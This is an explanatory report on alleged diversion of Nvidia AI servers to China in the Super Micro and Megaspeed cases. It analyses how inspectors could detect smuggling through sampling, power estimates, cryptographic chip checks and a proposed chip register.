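On 19 March 2026, a court in New York unsealed an indictment of three people who worked for or with Super Micro, a US server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". All three faced charges of conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States.

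### The alleged route to China

The allegations appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Between 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro, allegedly at the defendants' direction. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without anyone having a US licence. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

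The servers contained H100s and two newer Nvidia chips, the H200 and B200, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The paperwork named the Southeast Asian company as the end user, so an official who checked only the exports from the United States and Taiwan would have seen ordinary deliveries to a large customer.

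The March indictment calls the buyer "Company-1". People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that Company-1 was OBON, a Bangkok company, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was among the final customers, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Import records support the claim that Company-1 was OBON. OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply when Super Micro paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024, and rose again the following spring.

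When Bloomberg published its report in May 2026, US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing. Alibaba denied involvement, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON. Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that OBON helped create, also said it was not involved.

### Pleas, denials and new charges

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Sun first pleaded not guilty but later pleaded guilty, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Sun's guilty plea makes the prosecutors' general account more credible, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew. Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had pleaded not guilty, but prosecutors still describe Chang as a fugitive.

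Super Micro does not face charges. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the defendants had deceived the company and that nobody else there was involved. Liaw has left the company, and its independent directors have opened an investigation that also covers its export compliance programme.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also a fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used several companies to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips Nvidia had trouble finding in a 2025 audit. Prosecutors say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. They also allege that one of Shao's companies develops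 components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed has denied smuggling chips.

Taiwan brought its own case in August 2026, indicting nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that concealed illegal server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that the nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees. US prosecutors have since sent subpoenas to Nvidia, but a source cited in AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) says they are treating the company as a witness.

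### What the inspectors saw

Super Micro's own compliance staff became suspicious of the buyer more than a year before the government's inspection. The table combines the prosecutors' allegations with Bloomberg's account of the indictment.

| Date | What allegedly happened |
|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | The buyer brings in nearly $100 million of revenue in one quarter |
| October 2024 | Because of the rapid growth, Super Micro audits the buyer and pauses shipments |
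| April 2025 | Super Micro's compliance team pauses shipments again, but soon lifts the hold |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million worth of servers go to China |
| August 2025 | Super Micro's auditors visit warehouses where Sun has staged replicas |
| Several days later | BIS asks for a hold on all shipments to the buyer |
| December 2025 | The Commerce Department, BIS's parent, inspects the buyer's servers; Sun and another broker stage replicas again |
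| March 2026 | The court unseals the indictment |

Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers at sites where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. Before the December inspection, Sun and the other broker unboxed replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Security cameras recorded the work.

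These preparations suggest that the defendants expected inspectors to check the number of boxes, the labels, the serial numbers and perhaps the look of an unboxed machine. Someone who compared the stickers with Super Micro's sales records could have found a perfect match.

They apparently did not expect anyone to switch a server on, which would have exposed a replica immediately. The March statement mentions no such test by either group of inspectors. Running one would also have been difficult, because an eight-chip server needs about 10 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary wall socket supplies. The storage itself was suspicious, because AI chips lose value quickly as newer models appear, and a cloud company would rarely leave thousands of servers in boxes for months.

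The defendants also allegedly influenced who did the checking. According to Nonpro Archive, Chang worked with the buyer's executives to control access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The buyer paid for off-site entertainment for one of Super Micro's auditors during the August visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe how one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors who ask such a person about a missing document or a locked room get an explanation from the smugglers themselves.

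### What exposed the scheme

Something other than the replicas probably first exposed the scheme. BIS had asked for a hold on shipments several days after the August audit, so it already distrusted the company when government inspectors visited about four months later. In December 2026 the attorney general said the investigation had been running for more than a year, so it probably began before the inspection or at about the same time.

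Prosecutors did not explain in March what had prompted the hold. An auditor may have noticed something odd in August, or BIS may have acted on a tip, trade data or the buyer's sudden growth. The timing makes the audit the more likely cause, but does not prove it.

The published evidence comes mainly from people's communications and movements rather than a count of servers. Prosecutors describe encrypted messages about quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to deceive the compliance team, and they have camera footage from the warehouse. The inspection contributed indirectly, because Sun had to prepare for it and did so in front of a camera. Even inspectors who cannot recognise a fake can therefore be useful, because a smuggler has to buy replicas, forge leases and recruit helpers to satisfy them, and any of these steps may leave evidence for a prosecutor.

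The earlier audits show how a warning can fail to stop shipments. Super Micro's compliance team noticed the unusual growth in 2024 and twice paused deliveries before the August visit. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. If the April hold had lasted another month or two, most of the $510 million in servers would probably not have reached China that spring. A treaty could require exporters to report such holds to the treaty's regulator and let only the regulator lift them, so that managers who benefit from the sale don't make the decision.

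### How many servers to check

An inspector who faces thousands of servers will usually check a sample. Suppose that a share d of the servers is missing and the inspector picks n serial numbers at random from the seller's records. Each pick has a chance of 1 − d of landing on a server that is still there. The chance that all n picks do so is about (1 − d)^n, and the chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

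P = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If 10 per cent of the servers are missing and the inspector checks 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. The size of the site hardly matters if the sample is a small part of it, so 30 checks work almost as well for 20,000 servers as for 2,000.

Replicas make these checks much less reliable. If a replica stands in for every missing server and the inspector recognises a share r of the replicas examined, the formula becomes P = 1 − (1 − rd)^n. If 10 per cent of the servers are missing and the inspector recognises one replica in five, each check has a 2 per cent chance of revealing the diversion, and thirty checks have about a 45 per cent chance.

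| Share of servers missing | Chance that 30 checks find a gap | The same, with replicas recognised one time in five | Checks needed for a 95% chance | The same, with replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 96% | 5 | 29 |
| 10% | 96% | 45% | 29 | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 6% | 299 | 1,497 |

Even the 45 per cent may be too high, because the formula assumes that the inspector has an independent chance of noticing each replica. If all the replicas have the same design, an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. In the extreme case, one inspector in five always recognises the design and the other four never do. The chance of success with 30 checks is then one-fifth of 96 per cent, or about 19 per cent. More checks cannot raise it above 20 per cent, so a better test would help more than a larger sample.

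The alleged scale of the deception in the Super Micro case also suggests that an auditor who examined dozens of servers and noticed nothing probably could not tell replicas from real ones, or did not want to. If every server in a warehouse had been a replica and auditors had a one-in-five chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, 14 checks would have given them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

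The inspector also has to choose serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's sales records, because a sample taken from the warehouse floor cannot include missing servers. The buyer should not learn the chosen numbers before the visit. Without these precautions, a company that still had 90 per cent of its servers could make sure that the inspector saw only those. A friendly auditor can still choose a convenient sample, in which case the formula's prediction no longer holds.

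Sampling is a poor way to find small diversions. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 1,250 eight-chip servers. Under the 2025 draft treaty, three missing servers could form an illegal cluster elsewhere. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing the loss, an inspector would have to check about 790 of the 1,250, even without replicas. (The simple formula gives a higher number because it allows for checking the same server twice.) With a sample that large, it would make more sense to check every server.

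### The electricity check

An inspector can also check whether the buyer could have run the servers it bought. The inspector can do this without a visit by comparing estimates of how much power the chips would use and how much the buyer has.

Prosecutors gave the value of the sales rather than the number of chips. At about $250,000 for a server's eight H100s, $2.5 billion would buy 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts by itself. With its share of the server's other parts and of the cooling, the total is about 1.4 kilowatts:

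80,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts = 112,000 kilowatts, or 112 megawatts

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, also puts the requirement at more than 100 megawatts and notes that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity. If that capacity were 300 megawatts, OBON's purchases would need more than a third of it. OBON's only publicly announced site was what Bloomberg describes as a small data centre in Bangkok.

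The estimate is rough. Complete servers cost more than the chips inside them, so there may have been fewer than 80,000 chips. At $400,000 per server, about the average value in Malaysia's October 2026 seizure, $2.5 billion would buy servers containing 50,000 chips, which would need 70 megawatts. But some of the servers contained B200s, which use more power than H100s, and this would raise the total. An FBI official spoke of only "hundreds of servers" going to China, which is hard to reconcile with the dollar figures or the thousands of replicas. Even so, 70 megawatts would be far too much for a small data centre.

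The buyer might have had a lawful explanation, such as storing servers while it waited for a new building or selling them to other companies in Thailand. A person familiar with Siam AI's operations told Bloomberg that OBON was one of the company's suppliers. Thailand's total capacity is therefore a useful second comparison, because it limits how many servers OBON's Thai customers could have run in total. Servers that went to customers in other countries should appear in export records.

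The same calculation could have given grounds for suspicion well before the August audit. The sales of nearly $100 million in the spring of 2024 correspond to about 400 servers, which need 4.5 megawatts, a load that a small data centre might be able to supply. The $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China within a few weeks a year later corresponds to roughly 2,000 servers, which need 23 megawatts. Super Micro could have refused to ship them until the buyer showed where it would install and power them.

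The defendants allegedly helped produce false lease agreements to suggest that the buyer had enough data centre space, so they seem to have expected to be asked about it. A compliance team should therefore get its evidence from someone other than the buyer, for example by calling the data centre's owner or asking the electricity supplier how much power the site can draw.

This check is especially useful to a treaty regulator because it works in a country that has not joined. Exporters in signatory states can supply the sales figures, and estimates of national data centre capacity are often public. Satellites could also recognise a 112-megawatt site, although a company could spread its servers over many smaller sites. The check is less useful in Malaysia, where 112 megawatts would be only 8 per cent of data centre capacity. It also cannot detect small diversions, since 100 chips need only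 140 kilowatts.

### Proposed remedies and their cost

Avellar and Grunewald use the indictment to suggest how inspectors could avoid being fooled the same way. The buyer would name its representatives in advance, and inspectors would compare their credentials with that list on arrival. Inspectors would also check labels for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works. A stronger but slower check would use the cryptographic identity inside each chip.

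| Remedy | What it would reveal | How a smuggler might respond | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential checks | An impostor | Bribe a genuine employee or lawyer | A list of names and a few minutes at the door |
| Label examination | Stickers that someone has moved | Make better copies of the labels | Training and a few minutes per server |
| Powered-on tests | Replicas that do not work | Put a cheap working computer in the case | A suitable power supply, cooling and perhaps half an hour per server |
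| Cryptographic identity | Any machine without the registered chips | Pass the questions to the real chips elsewhere | A powered-on server, software and the manufacturer's records |

The cryptographic check works because each chip holds a secret key that never leaves it. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica can't sign the number because it has no key, and a recorded answer would fail because the number is new each time.

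A smuggler could still hide a connection in the replica and forward the number to the real chip in China, which would return a valid signature. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network, or make it harder by timing the reply. Proposals to check a chip's location remotely also rely on timing. Inspectors would also need to check every chip in the server, or a smuggler could leave one genuine chip inside and remove the other seven.

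The cryptographic check may be worth the extra time it takes per server. If replicas have replaced 10 per cent of the servers and inspectors recognise a replica one time in five, they need 149 visual checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A cryptographic check that never mistakes a replica for a server needs 29, so it would save time overall even if it took up to five times as long per server. At half an hour each, 29 servers would take one team about two working days. Servers stored in a warehouse would take longer, because someone would have to move them to a site with enough power.

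Credential checks cost so little that inspectors should do them everywhere. Visits are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that this would not fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its work. They suggest that accredited private auditors could do some inspections. The alleged "friendly" auditor shows the danger in this. A buyer or exporter who chose and paid the auditor could look for one who asked few questions, so the regulator should assign auditors.

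The draft treaty has a related weakness. The country under inspection must approve the inspection team, so it could reject specialists who know how to recognise a replica. Limiting how many times it can object to individual inspectors would reduce the problem.

Inspectors could not run any of these tests in a state outside the treaty without permission. BIS had some influence over the buyer because it had stopped the buyer's supply of servers, and the buyer may have accepted the December inspection in the hope of getting the hold lifted. Exporters in signatory states could make the same bargain explicit by writing powered-on tests into their sales contracts and refusing further deliveries to any buyer who failed one. But they would have to start testing while the first orders were still small, because a hold on new servers cannot recover those already delivered. By December 2025, the buyer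 had received about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

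## Counting chips in the Megaspeed case

The dispute over Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, is about how many chips it has. Between 2023 and November 2025 the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, according to Grunewald. Nvidia has since said that it identified nearly all the others, but it has not published a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the United States and Singapore were both still investigating in November 2026.

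### Who owned and financed Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023, when it split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. It buys AI chips, installs them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out their computing power. It quickly bought about $2 billion worth of chips, mostly through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Tom's Hardware describes Megaspeed as Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

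Megaspeed's ownership matters because US rules at the time generally let a company rent restricted chips to Chinese customers if the chips stayed outside China and neither their owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered there. C4ADS finds that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 met two employees and were told that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba, a major customer, reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Grunewald thinks it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips.

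A tiny office with billion-dollar orders could be a front company or a start-up that a large customer was paying to expand. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives some support to the second explanation. The report covers 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion on paper. In March 2025, Megaspeed recorded deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for another 440, both from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. At roughly $3.5 million each, these were probably full racks of 72 chips from Blackwell, a newer Nvidia generation than the H100. If the two entries do not overlap, Alibaba wanted the use of about 76,000 Blackwell chips. According to customs data, more than half of Megaspeed's imports, or over 68,000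 chips, were Blackwell.

Demand from Alibaba could explain why Megaspeed bought so many chips, but it does not show where they went. The contracts do not show any hardware reaching China, and Reuters could not establish which deals the parties carried out.

### The stock balance

A stock balance compares the chips that should be at a company's sites with those that inspectors find:

Chips not located = opening stock + arrivals − departures − chips counted

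Megaspeed was a new company in 2023, so its opening stock was presumably zero. Published accounts mention no lawful departures. That leaves:

0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

The missing chips make up 37 per cent of the imports and, at the average import price, are worth about $1.7 billion. Even if they were all H100s, together they could reach the 2025 draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under six hours.

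The arrivals figure could be too low because it covers only two countries, and Megaspeed also has a Thai subsidiary. It could be too high if a server went first to Malaysia and then to Indonesia, because both countries would record an import, or if some of the imports replaced broken chips. Contracts are no more reliable, because adding them all up might count some servers twice. For example, Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies signed a $44 million agreement with each other for 200 servers.

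The balance also needs a cut-off date. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Malaysian records showing that at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell model, arrived in November 2025. If the total of 136,000 includes these chips but Nvidia's auditors had finished before they arrived, the gap falls to about 32,000.

Those GB300s probably match a July 2025 order listed in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The order was for 249 GB300 "computing modules" at $804 million, or $3.23 million each, from Aivres, a Californian company with ownership ties to Inspur. The November imports also work out at $3.23 million per 72 chips. If a module is a 72-chip rack, Megaspeed ordered 17,928 chips, only 384 more than the customs records show arriving.

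Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month before that order. If the match is right, a server maker supplied Megaspeed despite the ban, and a list of Nvidia's own sales would not reliably show what Megaspeed held.

Published accounts differ on what the 50,000 missing chips are. Grunewald describes them as chips that Nvidia looked for and failed to find. Stanciuc describes a shortfall in the count that Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. If Grunewald is right, the auditors had a complete list and some servers were absent. If Stanciuc is right, the list was incomplete, and auditors could have found every server on it without ever looking for the other 50,000 chips. Both accounts draw on Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not corroborate each other.

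A single total also leaves out the mix of models. Fewer than 68,000 of the imports were older than Blackwell, so if Nvidia did find 86,000 chips, more than 18,000 of them must have been Blackwells. Nvidia could show this by publishing its count by model. The mix also affects how serious the gap is, since 50,000 GB300s would supply more than twice the computing capacity of 50,000 H100s.

### Material unaccounted for

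Nuclear inspectors use the same equation. They call the result "material unaccounted for," the difference between the uranium or plutonium that a plant's records imply and the amount that a physical inventory finds. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, the result is almost never exactly zero, because scales and chemical analyses have small errors and some material sticks to pipes or leaves in the waste. Inspectors estimate how large a difference those errors could produce. If the actual difference is larger, they recheck the records, measure again and ask the operator to explain.

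Such a gap can be large without any theft. By 2003, after about 25 years of operation, Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant had some 200 kilograms less plutonium than its records implied, about 3 per cent of the total. Japan attributed most of this to faulty estimates of what the spent fuel had contained and to plutonium in the waste. But an operator who falsified the receipts could steal material and still report a difference of zero.

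For accounting purposes, chips are more like sealed nuclear fuel assemblies than nuclear material in powder form. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them instead of measuring them, and the count should match the records exactly. A gap of 37 per cent is therefore harder to excuse than it would be at a reprocessing plant. But the records can still be wrong, and several explanations would produce the same gap of 50,000 chips.

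| Explanation | Error in the balance | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips arrived after the audit | Arrivals cover a longer period than the count | Delivery dates for each serial number |
| Chips were in warehouses that auditors had not visited | The count is too low | A visit to the warehouses |
| Customs data include some chips twice | Arrivals are too high | Serial numbers on invoices and packing lists |
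| Megaspeed lawfully sold or returned chips | Departures are not zero | Contracts, and the new owner's inventory |
| Someone sent chips to China | Departures are not zero, and someone hid them | The same serial numbers in China |

In November 2026, Bloomberg traced a serial number of the kind the last row requires. According to *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026), the Chinese company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a loan, and the loan filing gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte. The data centre has links to Megaspeed and its former chief executive, Alice Huang, but Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

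The rack is good evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai, but not that they were Megaspeed's. Megaspeed placed its largest recorded GB300 order with Aivres, so a Gigabyte rack may well have come by another route. Someone with a list of the serial numbers Megaspeed imported could settle this in minutes by checking the rack's serial numbers against it.

A government can act on a gap before it has that kind of proof. On 23 November 2026, the United States added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send them any goods subject to US export rules. The rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any diversion occurred. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Under a treaty,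 an unexplained gap could likewise be enough to suspend deliveries but not to declare a violation.

### Nvidia's changing account

Nvidia's public statements became more confident over time, but no more detailed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked additional warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips. By November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying the company had "counted every one".

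The first two statements are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia first saw the missing hardware in December, it could not have known in November that everything was in place. The November check may have used the incomplete list, or Nvidia may have accepted Megaspeed's word about the warehouses until someone could visit them.

"Substantially" could also allow for many missing chips. If Nvidia found 99 per cent of the 136,000 chips, the remaining 1,360 would fill 170 eight-chip servers, enough for dozens of clusters that would be illegal under the draft treaty.

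Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told reporters they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy. The two operators might have known the servers under another name, such as that of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, or the servers might have been removed between Nvidia's visit and the reporters' questions. Without counts for each site, nobody outside Nvidia can tell how many of the 86,000 chips are in doubt.

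The claim about warehouses is plausible, because Megaspeed may have lacked the electricity to run everything it had bought. At the H100's 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 136,000 chips would need 190 megawatts, and Blackwells use more. Megaspeed had 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site run by Bridge Data Centres, and in May 2025 it recorded an agreement for 96 megawatts with another operator, YTL. It also had leases elsewhere. If the YTL space was not ready by late 2025, tens of thousands of chips could have been in boxes for a legitimate reason. But boxed servers are also the easiest to divert. The date YTL handed over the space would show whether Megaspeed had a reason to store so many chips.

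### Whether a seller can audit its own customer

Nvidia had a financial interest in the result of its audit. If chips were missing, it could lose a customer that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its products. It could also face legal trouble, because an audit report would record when it learned of a possible diversion. Grunewald adds that Jensen Huang had spent years insisting there was no evidence of chip smuggling while lobbying to sell more chips to China. A gap of 50,000 chips would have undermined that argument.

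Disclosures in autumn 2026 added a personal conflict. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation after Jensen Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang, who is not a relative. He resigned in November, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Stanciuc also reports that in late summer 2025, a few months before the audit, Nvidia's general counsel called the US official in charge of chip export controls to ask whether the official's agency had played a role in Alice Huang's detention in Singapore. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that police had impounded her passport but concluded in February 2026 that there was not enough evidence of any offence relating to the company's declarations.

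Outsiders can't verify the count by Nvidia's auditors and now have more reason to doubt it, though none of this shows that the auditors miscounted. The commercial conflict of interest would have existed even if the two executives had never met.

The US Department of Commerce began its own investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025, according to a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. They could use the visit to test the company's account, but they had little opportunity to count servers there. The ministry says the servers under investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market.

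Fortune (2025) relays a report that Nvidia also asked Super Micro and Dell to check whether their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. The alleged pressure on Super Micro's compliance staff to release shipments suggests that server makers have much the same conflict of interest as Nvidia.

Even so, sellers have some advantages over governments in inspecting chips. Nvidia knows its own products and can threaten to stop supplying them, which gives a customer in Malaysia a reason to open its warehouses. A US official would need the customer's consent and probably the Malaysian government's. A treaty could use a seller's audit as an early warning. The seller would have to send the regulator the serial numbers it found and did not find at each site, instead of a statement that all was well. The regulator's inspectors could then revisit some of the sites without telling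 the seller which ones.

### Rented chips and diverted chips

Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed concerns Chinese companies using its chips remotely, which a stock balance cannot detect. When Alibaba rents a server in Malaysia and uses it over the internet, an inspector will still find the server in its rack with the right serial number, so the count will match the records even if a Chinese company uses every chip in the building.

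Diversion moves the chip itself, which matters to a regulator because a landlord, a cloud company or a government can end a rental by disconnecting the customer, but can't disconnect a server that is already in China. A treaty that only restricted where chips could be would permit Megaspeed's rentals, so a treaty meant to limit how much computing a non-signatory could do would have to cover rentals too, as the 2025 draft does. The United States extended its licensing to some rentals in November 2026.

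The two activities leave different evidence. A rented server uses electricity around the clock and earns a fee. Megaspeed recorded monthly service agreements with Apex worth about $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024. If a chip rented for $2 an hour, or about $1,460 a month, a $15 million agreement would pay for roughly 10,000 chips. An inspector could compare such fees, and the electricity bills, with the number of chips Megaspeed said it was renting out. The comparison would be rough because rents vary. Still, a company that claimed to rent out 100,000 chips but earned only enough for 10,000 would have to explain the difference.

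Rental can also hide diversion, because a customer's fees and login records show that the chips are working but not which country they are in. Someone still has to see the servers or check their location by technical means.

The end of a rental is also risky. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres ended Megaspeed's contract and gave the 68.4 megawatts to another company. That much power could run almost 49,000 H100s. Any servers that Megaspeed had there would have had to move out of a site that auditors knew about. A treaty could require landlords to report the end of a large lease in advance, so that inspectors could record the serial numbers before the servers leave and check them again at the next site.

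### What independent inspectors would need

To settle the count, inspectors would first need a better list than Nvidia's. They would collect serial numbers from every company that supplied Megaspeed, including Aivres, and match them with customs declarations in each country where the chips arrived. They would then choose a cutoff date and remove chips delivered after it from the list. Inspectors could do this before visiting any site, and it would show which of the two accounts of the 50,000 chips was right.

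Inspectors would also need access to every data centre and warehouse at about the same time. If they spent a month going from site to site, Megaspeed could move servers they had counted to sites they had not yet visited. Serial numbers would expose a server that appeared twice, unless someone had changed the labels, so inspectors would still need to test for replicas. Putting tamper-evident seals on the racks they had counted would help.

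A sample would not be enough to establish exactly how many chips are missing, but a full count would be manageable. If all 136,000 chips were in eight-chip servers, there would be 17,000 servers. At one minute to find and scan each label, the count would take about 283 hours, or a week for a team of seven. Blackwell racks hold 72 chips each, so counting them would be faster if one scan per rack were enough. Travel and arguments over access would probably take longer than the scanning.

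Legal access is the harder part. The suppliers are in the United States and elsewhere, the parent company is in Singapore, and the chips went to Malaysia and Indonesia, with a further project in Thailand. Inspectors would need legal authority in all of these countries, or sales contracts that allow inspections.

The inspectors should also publish the number of chips expected, found and still missing for each model. Other governments could then at least see what "substantially" meant. Megaspeed could still keep its customers' names and site addresses confidential.

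Finally, the treaty would need a rule for chips that nobody can find. After a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, the regulator could count a missing chip as diverted when deciding on new deliveries or estimating a non-signatory's computing capacity, much as the 2025 draft treats broken chips as working ones. This would give Megaspeed and its suppliers a strong reason to show where the chips are, without finding the company guilty of anything.

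## A 2026 proposal for chip registers and location checks

The dispute over Megaspeed would have been easier to settle if inspectors had had a complete list of the chips it had bought and a way to check locations without visiting every site. Avellar and Grunewald propose both in their September 2026 paper. They describe ten ways to verify compliance with US export controls, all of which they think BIS could introduce within about a year. Six check where chips are. The other four check who is buying or renting them and why, and none of those four has an effectiveness rating above medium.

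### How the location checks compare

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
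| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location from response delays | Novel | High | Not invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. To rate effectiveness, they considered three kinds of adversary: a well-funded organisation linked to a state, a business that buys through shell companies, and a broker that exists to supply forbidden customers. A check rates high if all three would find it difficult to evade, medium if a sophisticated adversary could get around it, and low if an adversary with moderate resources could defeat it alone.

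Some of the high ratings look generous. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants prepared for inspections with replicas, so a visit probably deserves a high rating only if inspectors test the machines. Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that a capable adversary could falsify response delays, which suggests a medium rating for that check under their definition.

The 2026 proposal does not treat any one check as sufficient. Response delays would serve as a continuous first check, video as periodic confirmation, and visits would be used for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. Document checks are weak but cheap, and according to the proposal, language models could do much of the reading.

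### What a chip register would record

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central register of chips' serial numbers and owners, ideally covering re-exports from third countries as well as exports from the United States. They do not specify what companies would report at each stage of a chip's life, but a full register might work as follows.

| Event | What the register records | Who reports it | Who confirms it |
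|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, model, and the public key that matches the chip's secret one | Chip designer | Inspectors at the factory, if a treaty provides them |
| Assembly | Which chips are in which server | Server builder | The buyer, on delivery |
| Sale | New owner, date, delivery address and any licence | Seller | Buyer |
| Re-export | New country, owner and address, and any re-export licence | The company sending the chip | The company receiving it |
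| Repair | Serial numbers of the old and new chips | Data centre | The firm that takes back the old chip |
| Scrapping | Date and method of destruction | Last owner | An inspector or accredited recycler |

The confirmations would let the regulator spot chips that have left one owner without reaching the next. If a seller reported a delivery and the buyer had not confirmed it after, say, 30 days, the regulator would know which serial numbers to ask about. The register in the 2025 draft treaty would be less useful for this because it lists clusters at declared sites, so it would miss servers in transit between sites.

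Chip companies already hold some of this information. Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace the Blackwell rack in Shanghai to its manufacturer. A register would also have shown whether Megaspeed had ever owned that rack.

The proposal is weakest on re-exports. Avellar and Grunewald expect that some countries will not cooperate enough for the register to cover them. Suppose a data centre operator in such a country lawfully sells 100 servers to a company in a neighbouring country, and neither reports the sale. The register still lists the servers at the old address. When the regulator asks about them, the operator may produce a sales contract, and the regulator can then correct the entry and question the buyer. If the data centre has closed or the operator refuses to answer, the regulator cannot trace the servers any further.

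A treaty could reduce this problem by holding the last registered owner responsible for a chip until someone else confirms receiving it. Owners would then have a reason to report sales even if their own government did not require it, because an exporter could refuse to supply them until they accounted for the missing chips. The regulator should also mark the missing chips' entries as unconfirmed, so that nobody mistakes an old address for a chip's current location.

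### Random return requests

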